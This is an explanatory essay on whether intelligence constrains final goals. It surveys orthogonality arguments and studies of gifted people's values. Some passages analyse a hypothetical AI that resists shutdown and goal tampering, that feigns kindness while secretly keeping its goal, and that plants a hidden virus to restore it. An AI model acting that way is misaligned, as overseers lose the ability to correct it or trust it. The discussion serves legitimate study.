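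The human-level AI must also think of the right questions to ask the oracle. If it can only ask about plans it has already thought of, the two together may not be very intelligent. If it can ask for the best plan for achieving a goal G and get a good answer, the oracle must already contain a planner that can work toward any goal. This would be strong evidence that planning ability does not depend on having particular final goals.

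Even if all these recipes work, they don't show how common such agents would be. It could still be that 999 out of every 1,000 superintelligent agents want the same thing, and Armstrong does not claim otherwise. He expects particular teams to build the first very capable AIs using particular methods, probably focusing on a narrow target in the space of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

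### Choosing a successor

Armstrong's argument against convergence relies on goal preservation. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips must hand over its factory to one of two successors. Successor B is far more intelligent than successor A but wants thumbtacks.

| | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
| Paperclips it would make | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
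| Thumbtacks it would make | 0 | 10,000,000 |

The machine compares them by its present goal, because it has no other standard. B is the better engineer and would get far more of what it wanted, but the machine places no value on the ten million thumbtacks, so it strongly prefers A. If A and B are versions of the machine itself after two different upgrades, it would refuse the upgrade that would turn it into B for the same reason. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes this to be the default for an instrumentally rational paperclip maximiser, which will want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goals.

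Armstrong points out that if convergence were true, everyone who tried to build a superintelligence with some other goal would fail, even people who saw the danger and did all they could to avoid it. Immoral designers, for example, could program their machine not to care about morality, and it would come to care anyway. An agent that raised its own intelligence step by step would also be unable to keep its goal, however carefully it checked each step.

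The argument requires potential builders with a wide range of goals. Armstrong thinks they could exist, since human-level agents can want very strange things. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to frustrate someone else, like a vengeful person who despoils a country because a dead enemy would have hated it.

He adds that if builders often fail to give machines the goals they intended, the machines need not all end up with the same unintended goal. Failed attempts at a paperclip maximiser might produce machines that maximise staples, wire or applause, which would make goals more varied than the builders intended.

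All this makes it hard to believe that every superintelligent agent would converge, because a determined builder would only have to succeed once to create an exception. But an agent with a reason to resist a change in its goals may still be unable to prevent it. If agents converge only above some threshold of intelligence, an agent below it has to guard against something that happens only to minds more intelligent than its own. And if an agent's goals shift because of something it learns, it may never get the chance to compare a successor that keeps its current goals with one that doesn't.

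A rational agent would sometimes risk losing its goal. Suppose an upgrade would let the machine make ten times as many paperclips, but carries a 5% risk of changing its goal so that it makes none. The machine should accept, because its expected output would be 9.5 times what it was. Even an 80% risk would be worth taking, since its expected output would still double. After twenty upgrades with a 5% risk each, only about 36% of such machines would still have their original goal, even though each decision to upgrade was rational. Whether the others would end up with similar goals depends on whether the accidents tend to change goals in similar ways.

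The idea of goal preservation owes much to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who derived it as one of several drives he expected nearly all advanced AIs to have. *AI prediction case study 5* criticises his evidence for another of these, the drive to improve oneself. Omohundro points to humans who want to improve themselves, but some humans do not. Some sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures, many reject high-powered careers, and the Puritan John Cotton thought that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro's model therefore assumes either that superintelligent AIs would differ from many humans, or that those humans would acquire the drive if they became superintelligent. Goal preservation similarly describes an agent that judges its whole future by one fixed standard, and it is unclear how many real agents do this.

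### When it pays to change

An agent can sometimes best serve its goal by giving up part of it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always choose to honour contracts, which makes other agents more willing to deal with it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) presents this kind of case as a counterexample to that thesis. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them.

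In their story, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

Some invented numbers show why this could make sense. Suppose the unaltered machine has a 10% chance of survival and would make 1,000 million paperclips if it survived, while the altered one has a 90% chance and would make 500 million. The change raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 million to 450 million, so the machine should make the change even though it cares only about paperclips when it decides.

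If nobody could see its utility function, the machine could get the same benefit by acting kindly while secretly caring only about paperclips. But in these cases other agents can see at least part of that function and treat the machine accordingly. Successful pretence would serve the old goal even better than a real change, so the other agents will demand evidence that is hard to fake. The machine might also hide a virus in its own code to restore the old goal later. Its altered self would not want this, so it would have to search for traps that its former self had left.

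An agent could also benefit from changing its goals in many other situations. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents will get nothing. An agent that visibly hates giving in to blackmail will attract fewer blackmailers. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could even make itself hate green paperclips, in the hope that its enemies will make lots of them to hurt it.

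A series of such changes can also turn a goal into its opposite. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goals to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because by their new, mixed standard the extra thumbtacks the three could make together are worth the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants a universe without paperclips, although it chose both changes. It could have prevented this by also making itself unwilling, at the first change, to accept any later change that was worse by its original standard.

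These examples count only against what Miller and colleagues call the strong orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in any given environment. (Arbital's strong form is a different claim, about how complicated such an agent has to be.) A more intelligent agent will probably understand bargaining better, so if it lives among others who can harm it, its intelligence will affect which goals it gives itself. The examples don't contradict the weak thesis, which says only that for more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which it is possible. For instance, an agent far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to win anyone's trust, so it can keep a goal such as making paperclips.

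Armstrong's restricted thesis is also unaffected, because it concerns which agents could exist, not whether they would keep their goals. The journal version, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, adds "strong" to the title and states that nothing in the analysis weakens arguments about the risks of AGI.

Miller and colleagues think that intense competition could make agents' goals nearly converge. They describe an environment in which many agents need the same scarce resources to survive, all have the same technology, and fail to limit competition. Any agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. Each agent gains an advantage by caring a little more than its rivals about things that influence others, such as staying loyal to allies, and a little less about its original goal. Its rivals must then do the same. Eventually the survivors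 have given up almost everything they originally cared about, and may all have nearly the same utility function. A former paperclip maximiser would probably still care slightly about paperclips if it had insisted that every change serve its original goal.

However, there might not be a single best utility function. Suppose that two passive agents split a prize of 10 equally, an aggressive agent takes all 10 from a passive one, and two aggressive agents fight and each lose 5. Aggressive agents do better when nearly everyone is passive, and passive agents do better when nearly everyone is aggressive. With these payoffs, the population settles at half aggressive and half passive. Competition would then preserve two utility functions indefinitely, so agents would converge on a small set of utility functions but not on a single one.

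### Whether competition favours a love of intelligence

Miller and colleagues describe agents that choose to change their goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that even if no agent chose to, those with the wrong goals would tend to lose to the others. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that selection turns agency into drives such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, and that these drives are more than tools for reaching other ends.

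The essay argues that maintaining a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. As a paperclip maximiser learned more physics, it would have to keep working out which arrangements of matter counted as paperclips. It would also have to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that this goal was an accident of its training, and resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. The essay predicts that the maximiser would lose to rivals that valued intelligence, knowledge and keeping their options open for their own sake, since they would have no such goal to maintain.

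New knowledge can undermine a goal. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven, and then works out that heaven does not exist. But many goals survive even a radical change in how an agent understands the world. Students who learn quantum mechanics find that solid objects are very different from what they had thought, and most of them still like the same music. Paperclips seem more like music than like heaven, because a better theory of matter would change what the agent believed they were made of without showing that they didn't exist.

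A more basic reply is that an agent with a narrow goal can have reason to act in the same way. A paperclip maximiser that expects a long struggle has good reason to study science, gather resources and keep its options open before making paperclips. The essay accepts this, but argues that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and in unforeseen situations. An agent that wants intelligence only as a means might stop pursuing it too early.

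But loving intelligence for its own sake has disadvantages too. The essay mentions people who ruin their lives over chess. An agent that loves knowledge may use a lot of resources to gain knowledge that never helps it survive, whereas a patient paperclip maximiser would seek only knowledge it expected to be useful. Agents are less competitive if they put too many resources too soon into their final goals, whether those are making paperclips or doing pure mathematics. So competition may select for patience, which is compatible with many final goals.

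Selection also takes time. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, but maintaining a narrow goal slows one agent's growth to 9.9% a year while the other grows by 10%. After a century, the narrow agent still has about 48% of the total. After a thousand years it has 29%, and after ten thousand years about 0.01%. Finite resources could not sustain those growth rates for ten thousand years, so growth might stop while narrow agents were still common. A bigger slowdown would eliminate them sooner, but the essay does not estimate its size.

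Competition might also end early because one agent wins. The essay treats this as its opponents' strongest argument. An AI with a stupid goal would not need to keep winning forever if it once became powerful enough to disable all its rivals. The essay replies that even a sole ruler must repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it cannot fully predict, all of which require intelligence. That is true, but the ruler could value intelligence as a means to these things, and no rival would remain to punish it for having paperclips as its final goal.

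Selection also does not always favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful because they suit their environments, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete very intelligent ones. The author replies that ants are not competing with humans to rule the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This reply holds for conflicts in which intelligence brings that kind of control, but not for every environment in which agents compete.

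If selection made goals converge, those goals might have nothing to do with morality, as the essay acknowledges. The competitors that Miller and colleagues describe might value keeping promises because allies reward it, but they might also want to be good at blackmail.

The essay lists several findings that would count against its argument, such as AI models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or agents with rigid, narrow targets that regularly beat lovers of intelligence in complex environments. These findings would be evidence of what usually happens to agents, which Armstrong's recipes do not show.

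### Whether an agent could think well with only one value

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen gives a different reason to doubt that a paperclip maximiser could be very intelligent. He thinks values help an agent think because it uses them to decide what to ignore. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it, and vision picks out dangers and opportunities while largely filtering out the rest of the scene.

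Without such filters, an agent would have far too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, and the real world is much less orderly than chess. A paperclip maximiser that tried to list everything that might interfere with production would have to include rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, then work out how its remedies for each would affect the others. Heylighen concludes that an agent with a single rigid goal could never be flexible enough to carry out the plans that people fear.

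Chess programs are a problem for this argument. They have at most one goal, winning, yet they play superbly because they have good ways of evaluating which positions are promising. An agent therefore needs something to direct its attention, but this can be a rule of thumb that serves its final goal rather than a separate final goal. Heylighen can reply that rules of thumb for chess are useless elsewhere, and that only a rich set of values will work in an open-ended world. That might be true of animals, but he does not show that nothing else could direct an agent's attention in such a world.

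Even if he is right, intelligent agents would not necessarily converge on one goal. He thinks organisms have many conflicting values because different situations call for different responses, and that a superintelligent AI would need this variety too. His argument therefore counts as much against a universal final goal as against the single goal of making paperclips.

Heylighen also expects selection to favour very different AI systems from those in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. He argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text, and that people then select them for being useful. In his view, this makes them submissive, even sycophantic, and gives them no drive for power. The essay predicts power-seekers because it assumes that agents have to survive against rivals, while Heylighen has in mind products that have to please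 their users. If goals depend on selection, agents under different kinds of selection may converge on different goals, however intelligent they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend orthogonality in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. They argue that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder, in principle, than pursuing it as a means to something else. Their argument is much like Arbital's about the aliens who pay for paperclips, but their example is a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She would not give up just because cubes are boring, unless something more interesting paid equally well. They think a mind that wanted cubes for their own sake would not give up for that reason either.

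Heylighen would presumably say that the seller's abilities depend on her other values, and that a mind without those values would not know what to pay attention to. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other mind could use whatever the seller needs for making cubes, including a sense of what matters, as a means. Their claim fails only if some abilities require the agent to care about certain things for their own sake.

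Like Bostrom, they do not claim that all goals are equally easy to instil. They expect gradient descent, which trains modern AI by making many small adjustments to a neural network, to favour preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. This prediction about what people will build could be wrong even if orthogonality is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss evolved minds, using a dialogue between two alien birds who think a nest should contain a prime number of stones. The first bird hopes that other advanced species will eventually give themselves a sense of humour and correct nests, because it would take so little effort. The second replies that they might well want to change and grow, but would have no reason to choose those particular changes. She thinks love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species, and is less hopeful about machines. If she is right, different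 species could share some final goals because they evolved under similar conditions, and a mind that originated differently would not acquire those goals just by becoming more intelligent.

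## How much the goals of very intelligent people differ

Humans share an evolutionary history, so if similar origins give minds similar goals, brilliant people should agree with one another more than brilliant aliens or machines would. Armstrong begins his paper with thirteen scientists, mathematicians and inventors who seem to have agreed about very little. They include Robert Oppenheimer, who was on the political left, and John von Neumann, who was on the right, as well as the republican Évariste Galois and the tax collector Antoine Lavoisier, whom the French revolutionaries guillotined.

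He thinks their ethics ranged from very humanitarian (Charles Darwin, and Albert Einstein outside his private life) through amoral (the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun) to commercially belligerent (Thomas Edison) and vindictive (Isaac Newton). At the far end he puts four men who had the chance to do genuine evil and did it. Oswald Teichmüller and Philipp Lenard were committed Nazis, Shirō Ishii ran a Japanese army unit that killed prisoners in germ-warfare experiments, and Ted Kaczynski posted bombs to strangers.

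Armstrong says these examples hint that high intelligence has no strong effect on ethics. Later in the paper he also uses human variety as an existence proof, arguing that if any human has ever had a goal, a human-level AI could have it too.

### Copying a person's goals

If engineers learned to copy a particular human brain in software, the copy would want whatever the original wanted. One person with a goal, however rare or bizarre, would therefore be enough to show that software could have it too. Armstrong thinks other methods of giving software human goals would probably also work, because humans are the only model of general intelligence that designers have, and human goals are the easiest for them to understand. To illustrate human motivation, he cites foot fetishists, self-cannibals and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions.

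A copy has the original's abilities as well as its goals. Copying a self-cannibal of average intelligence would show only that a mind of average intelligence can have that goal. To make a brilliant one, engineers would need a brilliant self-cannibal to copy, or a way to change a mind's goals without changing its abilities. Armstrong suggests rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. He also imagines a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives but has no wish to meet the people he saves. Engineers might operate on a copy of this man to replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". Armstrong admits that this is more speculative.

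The proof also requires that the person wanted the thing for its own sake. If a hired killer wants only the money, his copy will too. Armstrong answers that the machine could have two parts, a human-level mind that cares most about survival and a simple program that measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the mind if progress stops. The whole system would then work towards that goal. If the mind were anything like a human one, he expects it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors.

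### Different goals or different beliefs?

The list of scientists supports a claim about how much intelligence constrains goals, and this takes more argument. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Everyone on the list was highly intelligent.
2. Their final goals differed widely.
3. If high intelligence strongly constrained final goals, the goals of highly intelligent people would not differ so widely.

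If all three are true, intelligence does not strongly constrain final goals, at least at human levels.

One could object to the first premise that scientific talent is narrower than the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situations. Galois died at 20 after a duel, and Kaczynski's bombs did nothing to halt industrial society. But von Braun persuaded two rival governments to pay for his rockets, and Edison succeeded in business as well as in the laboratory.

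The second premise is harder to establish, because people who want the same thing can act in opposite ways. Suppose two advisers both want as few people as possible to die in war. Attacking an enemy now would kill 10 million people, while waiting risks a later war that would kill 100 million, and the advisers disagree only about how likely that later war is. One puts the chance at 5%, expects 5 million deaths from waiting, and opposes the attack. The other puts it at 50%, expects 50 million deaths from waiting, and supports the attack.

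We can tell these cases apart by imagining that both people had the same information, including the same forecasts, and faced the same options and pressures. If they would then choose alike, the original difference came from their beliefs or circumstances; if not, they have different final goals or weight the same goals differently. We can't run this test on people who have died, but their biographies sometimes contain a rough version of it, in which a disputed fact becomes known or someone moves to a new country.

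Oppenheimer and von Neumann disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the American government against a crash programme to build it. Von Neumann wanted it built, and he also favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The committee had moral objections to a weapon that could kill civilians without limit, but it also doubted that the available design would work. When Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951, Oppenheimer largely dropped his opposition. So a good part of the disagreement was about a technical fact. Von Neumann's politics also came partly from his circumstances. He had lived through a short communist dictatorship in Budapest as a teenager, and he expected war with the Soviet Union sooner or later. The two men may have weighed civilian lives differently, but their politics are weak evidence that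 they did.

The contrast between Lenard and Einstein holds up better. Lenard did important experiments on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein explained the effect. Lenard later denounced Einstein's theory of relativity as Jewish physics. He grew more hostile as the evidence for relativity accumulated, though that evidence should have changed his mind if false beliefs about race were the cause of his hostility. Hatred or wounded pride seems to have produced those beliefs.

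Ishii knew what his prisoners suffered. He may have believed that the experiments would help Japan win the war, a pressure Darwin never faced. But as a medical student, Darwin could not bear to stay and watch operations performed without anaesthetic, even though they were meant to help the patient. It is hard to believe he would have run Ishii's unit even if he had shared Ishii's beliefs about what the experiments would achieve. The two men seem to have given very different weight to other people's pain.

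Kaczynski's case suggests that a person's stated reasons may be a poor guide to their goals. In his manifesto, he argued that industrial technology destroys human freedom, which makes the bombings look like the result of a mistaken theory. But years before the first bomb, he had written in a private journal that his motive was personal revenge, so refuting the manifesto might not have stopped him.

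The test therefore removes some of the variety on the list, mainly political differences, but it leaves a wide difference in final goals between people who cared about strangers and people who did not.

### Hand-picked names and shared drives

Armstrong picked his examples to show variety, and he says that many scientists have held entirely conventional views for their time. If 99% of 10,000 eminent scientists had almost the same final goals, the remaining 100 would still fill a list more than seven times as long as his. The list can refute the claim that everyone as clever as these men wants the same things, but it cannot show how common such differences are, or whether clever people differ from one another less than other people do, which is what the third premise needs.

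Using famous people as examples may also hide some variety in goals. Armstrong points out that people become famous only if their societies allow them to rise, which filters out some motivations. He also notes that few scientists have been in a position to do anything truly evil; most microbiologists, for example, never have control over an army's prisoners.

Most scientists hold conventional views, which vary between societies. Conventional scientists in Catholic Spain in 1650 would have had different views about God and about what to do with their lives from those in secular Sweden in 1950. If intelligence largely determined what people want, the cleverest people in different societies should resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours. Conventional scientists instead share their neighbours' outlook, which suggests that upbringing and surroundings matter more.

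A defender of convergence might reply that this variety is superficial and that nearly everyone ultimately wants status, comfort and the good of their own family. Newton fought for the credit for calculus, Edison fought his competitors, and Lenard resented a more famous colleague, so perhaps all three wanted status and pursued it in different ways. This would fit Armstrong's remark that people's final goals vary less than their instrumental ones.

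We can check by asking whether the person would accept the same status or comfort by an easier route, like the runner who would take a cheque instead of running the marathon. Some people would not. Grigori Perelman, who proved a famous conjecture about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, turned down the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and later a prize of a million dollars. A drive for status no longer predicts anything if it explains both accepting prizes and refusing them, as it would if we said that Perelman wanted status in his own eyes.

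People with the same drives can also want conflicting outcomes. Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both wanted recognition as the inventor of calculus, and each saw the other as an obstacle. Two mothers who each put their own child first have the same kind of goal, but they would rescue different children from a fire. Whether they want the same thing depends on whether one compares descriptions of their goals or the outcomes that would satisfy them. People of ordinary intelligence also want status, comfort and the good of their families, so finding these goals in brilliant people does not suggest that intelligence makes goals converge.

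### Six values in the top 1%

A better sample would be people chosen for their intelligence before anyone knew how they would turn out. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in the United States in 1971, comes close. It has followed more than 5,000 talented people in five groups, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, a review of research on scientific talent. Members of four groups took the SAT, a university entrance test, at about age 12 or 13, because ordinary school tests are too easy to separate very able children of that age from exceptionally able ones.

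Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, report on 677 of these people, 433 of them male, who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical or verbal reasoning. At 13 they had also filled in the Study of Values, a questionnaire that measures the relative importance of six values:

- theoretical: discovering the truth
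- economic: being practical and putting knowledge to use
- aesthetic: form and harmony
- social: unselfish love of other people
- political: power, influence and fame
- religious: making sense of the cosmos and one's place in it

Thirty-five years later, Bernstein and colleagues looked for those who had become eminent, a group that included professors at leading research universities, judges, business executives, and award-winning journalists and writers. *Annals of Psychometry* (2019), a blog post on the study, reports that about 10% had become eminent and guesses that the figure for the general population is about one in a thousand.

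SMPY's researchers had already combined the children's test scores and values to help predict what kind of degree they would have at 23. Bernstein and colleagues found that the same combinations helped distinguish people who became eminent in mathematical and scientific careers from those who became eminent in verbal and humanistic ones. A separate sample of 605 science and engineering graduate students gave a similar result over 25 years.

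In the earlier work on degrees, values and test scores together predicted better than either did alone. The children's ability in mathematics and language therefore did not fully reveal what they cared about. The answers of 13-year-olds were also more than passing moods if they helped to predict careers decades later. But a career is often a means to something else. A judge and a novelist may both want mainly to support their families, and two judges may have different reasons for taking the job.

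The questionnaire also has an important limitation here, because it measures only how strongly a person holds each value relative to the others. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) explain in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* that each person's six scores must add up to 240, an average of 40. If someone scores 60 on the theoretical scale, the other five scores must average 36. A woman who loves science may therefore get a lower religious score than her neighbour even if she is just as devout. Someone who cares passionately about truth and moderately about everything else can get the same scores as someone who cares mildly about truth and hardly at all about anything else.

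The scores therefore measure relative priorities, not how much a person cares overall. If greater intelligence made people care twice as much about everything, including strangers, their scores might not change. The questionnaire also has no scale for cruelty, revenge or racial hatred, so Lenard's and Ishii's six scores would have looked as respectable as anyone else's.

### Priorities among elite science students

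McCabe and colleagues studied graduate students who had been even more successful academically than most gifted children. In 1992, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) recruited 714 first- and second-year students, 48.5% of them women, from top American doctoral programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Their average score on the quantitative part of the national test for graduate applicants was 742 out of 800. By about the age of 50, 152 of them had become what the researchers call STEM leaders, such as tenured professors at major research universities or people with at least 20 patents.

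On the Study of Values, male and female students, leaders and non-leaders alike, gave high priority to theoretical values, and the students as a whole gave lower priority to religious ones. The students had been selected for their interest in discovery as well as for intelligence, because people who care little about discovering things rarely apply for a doctorate in physics, and top programmes rarely admit them. Their shared priorities therefore may not show that intelligence makes people converge on the pursuit of truth.

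SMPY's earlier comparison of these students with other people in the top 1% for mathematics supports that explanation. The men in the comparison group had profiles similar to the students', but the women had more balanced interests and values, and divided their attention more evenly between the sciences and the humanities. If mathematical talent by itself produced a dominant interest in scientific truth, these women should have had that interest too.

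Even within the student sample, men and women differed in their values. Among the leaders, men placed relatively more weight on theoretical and political values, and women on social and religious ones. Among the non-leaders, men and women differed on all six values. McCabe and colleagues also describe large individual differences on everything they measured.

Leaders and non-leaders of the same sex had similar values. The only significant difference in values was that male leaders were more theoretical than male non-leaders. Leaders and non-leaders differed more in how much of their lives they gave to work. The table shows averages, with standard deviations in brackets. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

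| Hours per week | Leaders | Non-leaders | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure in graduate school, men | 15.3 (8.8) | 19.2 (13.1) | −0.35 |
| Work in their mid-30s, men | 56.5 (9.5) | 49.4 (9.0) | 0.77 |
| Work in their mid-30s, women | 51.9 (10.4) | 46.0 (12.7) | 0.50 |
| Would work in ideal job, men | 57.9 (9.6) | 53.2 (10.5) | 0.47 |
| Would work in ideal job, women | 52.3 (9.3) | 46.4 (12.8) | 0.53 |

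Even the largest of these gaps leaves a lot of overlap. If the hours follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen male leader has about a 71% chance of having worked longer than a randomly chosen male non-leader. Hours also vary widely within each group. For example, about two thirds of the female non-leaders would have been willing to work between 34 and 59 hours a week in their ideal job.

The question about an ideal job works a little like the test for separating goals from circumstances, because it asks people to imagine a job without a bad boss or a dull project. For men, the gap between leaders and non-leaders shrank from 7.1 hours to 4.7, which suggests that some of it came from the jobs they had. For women, the gap stayed at 5.9 hours. The remaining gaps may still reflect circumstances, since someone with an ideal job could still have a sick parent or a young child. About a quarter of the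 sample did not take part in the mid-30s survey.

### What they wanted at 50

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers an older sample of 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. These proportions are far higher than in the general population, but at least nine in ten of the sample had none of these positions. Men and women had different priorities and divided their time differently, in line with their different careers.

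SMPY asked similar questions of the former STEM students when they reached 50, and of a group who at 12 had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. In both groups, women again rated part-time work and time for close relationships higher on average than men did, while men gave higher ratings to full-time work, high earnings and taking risks. A quarter of the women said they would be unwilling to work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job, compared with fewer than a tenth of the men.

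Answers to a broader question were more alike. When asked what made their lives worth living, 65% to 75% of the men and women in each group mentioned family, and 18% to 25% mentioned work. This is some support for the idea that people in different careers share common human drives. But when the researchers asked what was most important for fulfilment in life, only 40% to 49% mentioned family. People's deepest goals presumably did not change between two questions on the same survey, so the measured agreement depends partly on the wording of the question.

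The survey also let participants keep a real $20 gift card or give the money to a scholarship fund for talented teenagers from poor households. About 70% of each group gave it away. But the groups' median incomes were mostly well over $100,000, so giving up $20 is weak evidence of how participants would weigh strangers' interests against something they badly wanted.

### Comparing the spread with everyone else's

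These results show that people in the top 1%, and even in the top 0.01%, have different priorities. To find out whether intelligence narrows the range of goals, researchers would have to compare this variety with the variety among other people. No published study seems to make this comparison for final goals. SMPY's researchers say that gifted people's patterns of ability and interest are as diverse as those in the general population. That is evidence against a dramatic narrowing, but liking mathematics or art at school is not the same as wanting something for its own sake.

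A medium effect size among brilliant people is compatible with their being much more alike than everyone else, or much less. If every student's score moved halfway towards the average of the whole sample, the difference between leaders and non-leaders would halve, but so would the spread within each group, so Cohen's *d* would stay the same.

Researchers could directly compare how much goals vary using 677 people in the top 1% of intelligence and 677 people of the same age and sex from the general population. If both groups answered the same questionnaire and the scores followed a bell curve, researchers would detect a 10% difference in the standard deviation nearly four times out of five. The questionnaire would have to let people rate several goals as very important, and it would have to include unpleasant goals. Researchers would also have to look for clusters, in case the most intelligent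 people fell into a few groups with very different goals. Most researchers have instead asked whether average values change as intelligence rises.

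## Whether people's values shift as intelligence rises

If intelligence and goals were uncorrelated among humans, very intelligent people would on average care about strangers, tradition or power as much as everyone else does. A reliable difference in these averages would refute that claim. It would not refute Bostrom's thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It also would not show convergence, because the average can shift without people's values becoming more alike.

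*Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, puts the correlation between IQ and criminal behaviour at about −0.20. Squaring that figure shows that IQ accounts for about 4% of the variation in criminal behaviour. If concern for strangers correlated with IQ at +0.20 and both followed a bell curve, 56% of the more intelligent half of the population would care more than the typical person, compared with 44% of the other half. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people's, would have a 61% chance of caring more than someone with an IQ of 100. Concern for strangers would still vary 98% as much among people with an IQ of 130 as in the whole population.

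Small studies cannot reliably detect shifts of this size. *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,442 results from 131 meta-analyses. The median sample had 60 people, and the typical study had about a 12% chance of detecting a small effect. The paper also found signs that journals favour positive results, so published correlations may be too high on average.

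### What people say they value

Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, tested 15,552 Australian adults applying for jobs. The applicants answered a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and took tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning. More intelligent applicants tended to place more value on self-direction, benevolence (helping others) and universalism (understanding and tolerance), and less on security, tradition and conformity. All the associations were weak, according to a news report on the study, *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024).

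Applicants' vocabulary predicted their values better than their abstract reasoning did. This counts against the idea that reasoning power itself changes what people want, because vocabulary also depends on reading and schooling. Applicants with large vocabularies may have picked up their words and their values from the same books and teachers. The setting could also have affected the answers, since job applicants have a reason to seem independent and kind, and clever ones may be better at guessing what an employer hopes to hear.

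Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, seem to have found the opposite. In two studies with 1,320 participants in total, they measured how strongly people endorsed care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. More intelligent people endorsed all six less strongly. The coefficients linking general intelligence to care and equality together were −0.19 in the first study and −0.18 in the second. For the other four, they were −0.24 and −0.25. If these coefficients are treated roughly as correlations, intelligence accounted for 3% to 6% of the variation in endorsement.

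The two findings may be compatible. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaire usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores, so the scores show relative priorities, like those on the Study of Values. Suppose Ann rates both care and loyalty 5 out of 5, while Beth rates care 4 and loyalty 2. Beth endorses care less strongly than Ann but gives it priority over loyalty. If intelligent people were more like Beth, they would score lower on care in Zakharin and Bates's studies and higher on benevolence in Anglim and Marty's.

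A fall in all six scores might also have little to do with morality. Some people agree more readily than others with any statement on a questionnaire, and if less intelligent participants do this more, they will score higher on everything. Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that Zakharin and Bates prefer another explanation, which is that analytical thinking weakens gut reactions to right and wrong. But weaker gut reactions need not mean less concern for other people. A woman who doubts that everyone should earn the same might still give a tenth of her income to the poor.

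If clever people can reason their way to impartial benevolence, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest, they might be more willing to harm one person to save several. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) tested this in three studies with 675 participants. In two of them, participants read ten imaginary emergencies and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person in each. The other study added cases where the harm was plainly not worth it, such as torturing someone to stop them vandalising a bus stop, to separate concern for results from mere tolerance of harm. Across the three studies combined, the correlation between intelligence and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several was −0.02, and the data favoured no link over the expected positive link by a factor of 7.2.

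More than 60% of the participants were undergraduates at one Belgian university, whose intelligence presumably varied less than the general population's. This would make any real link look weaker. If the students' scores were two thirds as spread out as the population's, a correlation of 0.20 in the population would shrink to about 0.13 among the students. Bostyn and colleagues also point out that willingness to sacrifice one person differs from impartial concern for everyone, which might still be related to intelligence.

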